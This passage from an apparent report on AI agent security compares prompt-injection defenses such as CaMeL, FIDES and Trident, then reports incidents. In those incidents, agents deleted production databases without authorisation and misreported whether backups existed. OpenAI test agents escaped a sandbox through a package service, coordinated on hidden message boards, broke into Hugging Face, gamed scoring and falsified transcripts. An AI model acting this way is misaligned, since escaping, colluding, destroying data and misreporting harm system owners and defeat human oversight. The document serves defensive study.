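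The guarantee also doesn't extend to agents that give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database did not affect the agent that read it or the one that coordinated the job. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

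Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter stops any tool's output from entering the instructions. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

### Results on AgentDojo

Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as saying that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Other teams later reran the benchmark and also found that CaMeL resisted the attacks, but it failed many ordinary tasks.

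*Trident* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested CaMeL with the policies CaMeL's designers had written for the benchmark. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 34.1% for an undefended agent to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 82.5% to 42.3%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, completion fell from 86.6% to 46.4%, and no attack succeeded with or without CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival design, also reran CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

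Rivals have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. The *Trident* rerun also ended the task whenever a policy refused a call, whereas a real user could have approved some of those calls. The scores therefore probably understate what CaMeL can do with a person present.

Much of the loss comes from the policies. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the benchmark's banking tasks, it completed 66.7% of runs without policy checks and 37.5% with them. Fixing the plan in advance was often enough to stop the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task. The policies matter only in the other 47, and only three of 141 runs there failed without them when CaMeL used the model MiMo-v2.5. The benchmark's attacks did not target CaMeL's weak points, however, so the policies could be more valuable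 against a more determined attacker.

With Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL lowered the benchmark score by 40 percentage points and stopped no attacks that the model would not have resisted on its own. The case for using CaMeL despite that loss rests on attacks outside the benchmark. Adaptive attackers have broken models with excellent scores on fixed tests, and CaMeL would keep those attackers from changing its plan too.

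Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of CaMeL's designers co-wrote that study.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that, for the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The burden on people is harder to measure. The designers concede that people must write and maintain the policies, and that approval fatigue is a risk.

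### How labels spread

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, so restrictions build up as the program combines data. If two inputs have tags ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the output gets their join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, the least restrictive tag that keeps the restrictions of both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which a label is the set of people who may read something, and the join of two labels is their intersection. Suppose the employee, the hotel and the finance department may read the hotel's invoice, but only the employee and one colleague may read a private message about the trip. If a model reads both, only the employee may read what it writes afterward, even if it just repeats the price of the room, so the assistant can no longer put that price in an expense claim to the finance department.

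Researchers call this label creep, and it happens because joining labels can only add restrictions. CaMeL delays the problem by keeping values in separate variables. The program above gives the quarantined model one email at a time, so a private message would not affect the label on the hotel's price. If the program instead passed all the emails to the model at once to get a total, the total would inherit every email's labels.

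Labels can also spread through decisions. In *SPA* (2026), a loop over a collection passes the collection's label to everything inside the loop, because the number of iterations can reveal information. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores labels with files so they persist between sessions. After each command, it combines the labels of all the inputs and applies the result to the output and to every file the command created or changed.

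Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far careful design could contain the spread of sensitive labels. Without running any language models, they divided randomly generated tasks of four to 20 tool calls among agents that kept every label they picked up. They then measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Even an ideal layout could not prevent the spread. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points over that layout. Using more agents reduced the spread, but in well-connected networks the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

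Someone therefore has to remove a label at some point. Declassification releases chosen secret information, and endorsement lets a system treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. If the finance department endorses amounts from the hotel's billing address, the expense claim can go through, but so can a false amount sent from that address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests softer labels that estimate how much of each source is present in an output. These would restrict less, but a policy based on estimates would lose some of the certainty that strict labels provide.

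### Instructions found along the way

The finance department's note about itemising hotel bills is a problem for CaMeL even when every label is correct, because the privileged model has to write the program before the quarantined model reads the note. The quarantined model cannot then change the program, so unless the program already provides for itemising, the agent submits the expense claim without it.

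Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contains, and data-dependent otherwise. By their classification, 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, so the benchmark is fairly easy for agents with fixed plans. *Trident* introduced a harder test, ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on content the agent has to read. CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs on this test. The policy refused a harmless call in 574 runs because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

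A planner can prepare for more possibilities by writing more branches. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, which seems like the worst case because the planner cannot see the screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation, the protected version completed 57% within five attempts and 28% on a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is closer to what a user would experience. More branches also create more points where false content can steer the program.

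This approach defeats its own purpose if taken far enough. One banking task in Garby and colleagues' tests was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined the next action. The program had become an undefended agent, and two attacks succeeded.

### Later designs

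FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if reading it would add restrictions to the planner's context. A quarantined model can then answer narrow questions about the hidden text. With policy checks on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack in Microsoft's tests and completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with screens, an agent that called the planner at every step used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

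Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language whose label tracking they proved correct with a proof checker. Randori first tests its program on simulated data, where errors are harmless, and can mark particular untrusted values as trusted before it reads any real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the ordinary banking runs, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs failed, both on a task where the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified.

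*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) drops the rule that a model reading untrusted data cannot have tools, and instead uses the labels to decide which tools the model can still use. Garby and colleagues report that its policies also reduced the number of completed Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 to eight, compared with seven for CaMeL.

Trident lets the plan change but measures how much outsiders can influence it. Its planner can learn about an email only by asking questions with a fixed set of answers. Learning whether the email contains an invoice counts as one bit, and learning which of three known suppliers sent it counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The planner never sees the invoice amount but can pass it to a payment tool. A third model writes the policy without reading any outside content, and ordinary software checks every call. If an administrator allows β bits of answers and σ bits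 of feedback about whether actions succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action.

That bound is looser than it sounds. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits of answers and five of feedback, and those 24 bits allow about 16.8 million combinations. Even one bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits. *Trident* acknowledges that the limits played no part in its main results, which came from hiding text, checking the policy and asking the user.

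The table gives its results with GPT-4.1. The attack figures assume a user who approves every request.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
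| Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

The two designs that ask the user for approval completed far more of the tasks that depend on what the agent reads, but an inattentive user could let some attacks through. No ReplanInject attack succeeded against either design if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of the attacked tasks and Trident completed 64.4%. When the content determines which actions to take, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model. *Trident* concludes that, for a request such as "do what this email says", no policy can always distinguish the user's intention from an attacker's.

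There is little evidence that anyone uses these designs outside research, although developers can try them. CaMeL's code is public, and a released version of FIDES runs on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

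## Deleted databases: harm done with permissions the agent was given

CaMeL and the designs that followed it stop outsiders from changing an agent's plan. They do less when an agent chooses a harmful step without outside influence. Several organisations have lost live data this way since 2025. In each case the agent used access it already had or credentials someone had left where it could find them.

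### The code freeze at SaaStr

Replit runs a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with it. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction from the chat: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

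During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Replit apps then used a single database for both the test and live versions, though Lemkin had assumed the test version had its own.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent confirmed that it had acted without permission. It wrote that it had "panicked" after some database queries returned nothing, and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so nobody could undo the deletion. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

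SaaStr calls the false claim a lie, but it also mentions a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The model produced the word "panicked" when a user demanded a reason, so the word may have nothing to do with why the agent ran the commands.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, documentation access for the agent, and a mode in which the agent can only chat and plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a chat mode would enforce a freeze.

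### Two deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. According to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

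The agent needed an access token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production database with a single request that took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest other backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

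When Crane published this account, Railway still could not say whether the data was recoverable. Railway later recovered all of it, according to the company's own explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. The rule was about commands in Git, a version-control program, and did not mention storage volumes, though Crane treats the reply as a confession. The record shows that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

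In the other case, a person watched the deletion happen. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. He had left Terraform's state file, which lists what it manages, on an old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates, then gave it an archive from the old computer.

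Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, Grigorev's course platform. It then proposed having Terraform destroy everything listed in the file, as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev, who had not noticed that the file had changed, thought this seemed logical and let the command run.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 |
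|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One database for both testing and live data | A token for the whole hosting account | Terraform, with control of live infrastructure |
| Instruction | Change nothing without permission | Complete a task in staging | Delete only the duplicates |
| Backups | Rollback worked, although the agent denied it | Recent ones deleted from view with the volume | Deleted from view with the database |
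| Recovery | By Lemkin | By Railway, more than 30 hours later | By Amazon Web Services (AWS), about 24 hours later |

### Access, authorisation and intent

For each deletion, it helps to ask separately whether the agent could reach the database, whether it was authorised to make changes there, and whether the user wanted this change at the time.

A reference monitor can settle the first question because it checks whether the requester has the necessary permission. Railway's interface did this correctly at PocketOS. It authenticated the token, checked that the token permitted deletion, and carried out the request as it would have for any automated script.

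The monitor can settle the second question only if someone has put the owner's decision into its rules. Crane meant the token for web addresses, but its permissions covered the whole account. Lemkin's freeze withdrew the agent's authority to change anything, but he stated it only in the chat, in capital letters. If Replit had offered a switch that removed "write" from the agent's entry in the table of permissions, the monitor could have enforced the freeze.

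The third question is the hardest for a monitor to answer, because Grigorev had allowed Claude to delete infrastructure and wanted some of it deleted. A monitor could have compared the command with a list of the duplicates, but Claude itself was identifying which resources were duplicates.

A sandbox that enforced its policy perfectly would not have prevented these three deletions, because the policy allowed them. Preventing them would have required changing the policy.

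In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmless requests that agents carry out too broadly. They count an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changes something or reads from a sensitive location. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agents shown in the paper's illustration deleted the passwords. Ordinary file permissions would not help much, since an agent allowed to delete the junk can usually delete the other files in the folder.

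Stating the limits in the request helped. Claude Code never overstepped when the request said what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. The effect is not reliable enough to replace a permission check. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions and had another model continue them in the user's role. In one test, the agent had to edit a file but found it locked. When written instructions banned bypassing such locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. Most sessions showed no overreach, and the three models' average overreach scores were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10.

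### A faulty script with the same access

A badly written script could have deleted any of these databases. The underlying mistakes are also old: a credential that can do more than its job requires, and a test system that is not really separate from the live one.

An agent chooses its commands as it runs, whereas someone writes a script in advance for a particular job, and a colleague can read it and try it on a copy first. A typical script would have stopped with an error when the credentials didn't match, but the agent at PocketOS looked for another token and used it for something nobody had planned. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task and that this "interpretation can drift". A successful test of an agent is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than a successful test of a script.

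Lim and Neo tested a situation much like the one at PocketOS. The agent's own credential failed, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent misused the colleague's credential in one to six of 100 sessions. A single developer would rarely see this, but a company running thousands of sessions could expect it to happen if its agents could often reach such credentials.

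An agent can also give a persuasive but wrong account of what it did. A script's error message or log may be hard to understand, but it contains no reassurance or advice to give up. An agent's account can be correct, as when Grigorev asked where the database was and Claude answered that it had deleted it. But anyone deciding whether data is recoverable should still check the logs and ask the hosting company, as Grigorev did.

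### Separate environments and narrow credentials

Separate databases would have prevented the deletion at SaaStr. Replit now blocks its agent from modifying the production database and gives it a read-only copy to consult. But when the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to the production database. It warns about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but if the user doesn't confirm that a column was renamed, publishing deletes the old column's data. The published app can also write to the production database, so a bug in the code the agent wrote could still damage data there.

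PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the same token worked in both staging and production. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. At DataTalks.Club, Claude had advised keeping the new project's infrastructure separate, but Grigorev refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had also mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

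A narrower token would have stopped the agent at PocketOS. Crane complains that every Railway token effectively gives full access, while Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment but did not make the choice obvious. They may be describing different limits. Most of the tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted by where they work, but Crane wanted one that could only manage web addresses. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live database, though the agent could still have deleted the staging volume.

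Narrow credentials help less when the agent's job is to change live data. An agent that corrects customer records needs permission to write to them, and it can write the wrong thing. Railway's connector for AI tools offers only a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that an agent therefore cannot go rogue through it. But an agent could still use one of those tools on the wrong project if the user had granted it access to that project.

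### Undo and confirmation

Unlike any rule about permissions, making actions reversible works without anyone having to determine what the user wanted. Railway's website already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, and the owner could cancel the deletion during that time. The API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and extended it to backups.

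Backups have to be kept where the agent cannot delete them. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, one command removed the data and, as far as the owner could tell, its recent backups. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job restores one to a new database and runs a simple query to test whether the backup works. Grigorev has also turned on deletion protection, but notes that someone with the right access can turn it off. An agent with that access could do the same.

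Undo has other limits. Someone must notice the loss before the delay runs out, which is likely for a whole database but less so for a few altered records. Restoring the data did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday morning. And many harmful actions can't be undone. If the expense assistant deletes a receipt, the employee may be able to restore it, but the employee can't take back an email that a stranger has already read.

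How well confirmation works depends on what the person can see. Grigorev could have stopped Claude but did not, because the proposal to destroy what Terraform had created looked right. A useful confirmation prompt would have named the live database. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as one that uses a text message, because an agent could easily type a volume's name into a box.

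Zenla and Huang argue in *The Untrusted Tenant* that approval cannot scale because agents act continuously and in volumes no reviewer can inspect. Approval fatigue supports this argument where a person must approve every command. But deleting a production database is rare enough for a person to check properly, provided the system recognises the request as a deletion. Some evidence also suggests that asking helps. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the agent product OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

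### Operations failures and security failures

Grigorev calls the deletion "my fault", and Fortune (2026) traced it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. On this view, all these cases are ordinary operations failures. Engineers have always sometimes deleted the wrong database, and the remedies are backups, separate accounts and a second check of dangerous commands. Treating the cases as attacks would waste effort, because there was no injection for a detector to find.

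The losses continue even though these remedies are well known. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. We can't tell from such reports how often agents destroy data, or whether they do it more often than people with the same access.

Zenla and Huang treat the Replit case as a security problem, writing that "Autonomy plus access was enough." They recommend that engineers control what an agent can reach rather than try to establish whether the model is safe. Zenla has a commercial interest in this advice as chief technology officer of Edera, which sells isolation software, but Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier justified least privilege as a way to limit damage from accidents as well as attacks. An attacker who had planted an instruction in the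 code could also have used the PocketOS token, so narrowing the token's permissions protects against both.

The difference matters more after the data has been restored. Under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, the Replit deletion looks like a control incident, because the agent took a significant action nobody had told it to take and broke a rule its user had set. Replit had reason to examine why its agent ignored the freeze, as well as which database it could reach. The DataTalks.Club deletion fits the definition less well, since Grigorev had asked for a clean-up and let the command run.

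## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: agents that left their sandbox

The agents that deleted databases already had the access they needed or could find credentials for it, so they did not have to break out of anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox. They reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took over part of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. They also worked together, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

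Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its employees carried out the investigation with one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The sandbox and its package service

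The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the vulnerability named in the task. OpenAI uses the results to judge what an attacker could do with a new model and which safeguards the model needs before release.

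It is dangerous to give internet access to an agent that has been told to hack, and the agent might also find the answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI therefore ran the agents in separate containers without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound connections, block visits to prohibited destinations, and show which model had done what on the network.

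But agents often need to install software to do their work. Software packages normally come from public registries, so every container would have needed an internet connection. OpenAI instead ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package service, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies for the agents. This made installation more reliable, and the agents needed to connect only to a machine inside OpenAI.

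The sandbox was therefore allowed to connect to a service that could reach the internet. The agents found flaws that let them send requests through the service to addresses they chose. The service became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, where files left through an address the product needed to function.

Each agent had its own container, but the service also connected the agents to one another. Many runs used the same copy of the service and the same credentials, so one agent could leave text where another would find it. The agents wrote the first messages, in May, with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a security flaw. METR points out that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of sharing in their principle of least common mechanism,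 and Lampson's list of leaks includes a file that another program can read.

### From the first signs to disclosure

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to the package service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
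| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service. A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the service. OpenAI discovers the intrusion, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's systems |
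| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day |

People at OpenAI had seen important parts of the problem weeks before the attack. The staff who investigated the June alert linked it to agents using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. But according to the technical report, when the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Rebuilding the service erased the messages, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a side effect.

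The rebuild closed the routes OpenAI knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website by another route.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents three days later, after an alert about activity in its own network. Agents there had gained administrator access to a research cluster and were reading stored secrets. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

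### The scale of the attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when it resumed testing. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

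On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next day, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

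The agents also used other companies' services. In an update to its first disclosure of its part in the incident, OpenAI (2026) lists four accounts, each on a different service, whose credentials the agents had found exposed online. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the tasks may have had no proper solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR reports that the benchmark's designers think 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

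The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking the target programs. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent got the flag through the intended vulnerability. Much of their later work was an attempt to fool that check.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR concluded that the agents were more interested in how the scoring worked. It had a language model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The model classified scoring as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications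 in detail.

The two explanations overlap, since an agent could look for both on the same server. In August, OpenAI still described the search for solutions as a main motive, but it also reported that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because they expected the second check. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of motive than an explanation requested afterwards, like the one from Replit's agent, but it may still leave out some of what influenced them.

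The attack was specification gaming, but the second check it targeted existed only in a published paper and was never part of OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### Compared with hostile code written in advance

A malicious program can adapt only in ways its author prepared for, unless a person controls it from outside. The hijacked document converter, for example, might repeat a refused request until Janus killed it. OpenAI's agents changed their approach after a refusal. On 9 July, one of them gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went back to the package service and found a way through there.

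Anderson's panel planned for an intelligent opponent in 1972, and OpenAI compares the agents' methods to those of skilled human attackers. But the confined program can now do the attacker's work itself. Nobody had to write an exploit beforehand or send commands from outside, so a network filter that blocks such commands would have had nothing to block at the start.

Persistence made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products offer, and found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the message board. Training had also rewarded them for getting around obstacles. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training that had to save a social media post with a particular update time, using an interface that could not set one. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time directly, and the training process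 rewarded it for succeeding.

Because the agents cooperated, a discovery could outlast the agent that made it. If each of 10,000 isolated agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, about ten should escape, as with the 10,000 hostile pages. If the agents can share what they find, one success may let out every agent that reads about it. A sandbox that nearly always contains one agent may therefore do little to contain thousands that can communicate.

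The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. METR estimates that while this second agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents also developed ways to claim a job, ask others to wait and object to a plan. They often followed these conventions sensibly, but not always. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

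Some experiments were possible only with many agents. An agent stopped running soon after it submitted its answer, so it could not learn how the scoring worked and then try again. But it could leave behind a program that reported to the others when the scoring began. Other agents agreed to tests that could crash their runs or make them fail. After some hesitation, one wrote that its chances might already be close to zero and that the sacrifice was "rational".

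Agents also took on goals from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's servers because its user had not authorised this. Within six minutes, another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. This resembles indirect prompt injection because text from a source with no authority changed what the agent did, although the text came from a fellow agent rather than an outside attacker.

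A few agents refused to take part, and one successfully objected to a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that more than 90% joined in, even though many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. METR's search found at most six agents that had considered reporting the activity to anyone outside the board, and none did so.

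*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case besides the package service, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. Some posted under a name that looked identical to an administrator's.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sees a wider danger in this kind of communication, which he compares to a computer worm (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a worm has two parts, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. The package service combined these parts across separate sandboxes, and Green argues that email or shared documents could combine them across different people's personal assistants. The poisoned emails that spread between test assistants in 2023 worked this way.

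### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents also lacked the second model that reviews risky actions and the system prompts that OpenAI's products use. OpenAI did not apply chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, although it already used this on many training runs.

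After the incident, OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate "can drop over 100x" with the production system prompt and harness (the agent runtime). This suggests the same models would behave much better in the products people use. But the technical report describes the experiments as preliminary and does not give the underlying rates. It also names ChatGPT's harness in one place and the harness of Codex, a coding product, in another.

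Even a 100-fold reduction may leave too many failures when there are tens of thousands of agents. The result also concerns what the agents attempt, not whether the sandbox would stop them.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often stated their plans explicitly. But the company improved its monitors after studying the incident, so their success on the same records is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different incident. An alert would also have helped only if it had received a better response than the June alert did.

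The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that during a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Moody counts this as one of three major cases of agents evading their sandboxes, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the test ran with internet access on and hacking safeguards off. The agent could therefore get out much more easily than OpenAI's agents could. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, though when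 asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

### Whether the records can be trusted

Many of the agents tried to falsify the records of their actions because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI and METR disagree about how far the agents succeeded. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read.

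METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. The agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case, an agent ran a harmless command that should have printed a particular word, but the transcript recorded a different word. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' preparations for the deception were visible earlier in the transcripts.

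OpenAI may have meant only that no false entry misled a grader or monitor, but its wording is broader. METR's finding is more specific and comes with examples, so it is probably the better guide to whether individual entries are accurate. METR found no case in which an agent had successfully deleted or rewritten an earlier entry by 13 July, though it could not rule this out.

Agents could also have altered the messages, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored them. METR thinks they probably made no important changes, partly because they had little reason to. The transcripts also have gaps, many of them from container restarts. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

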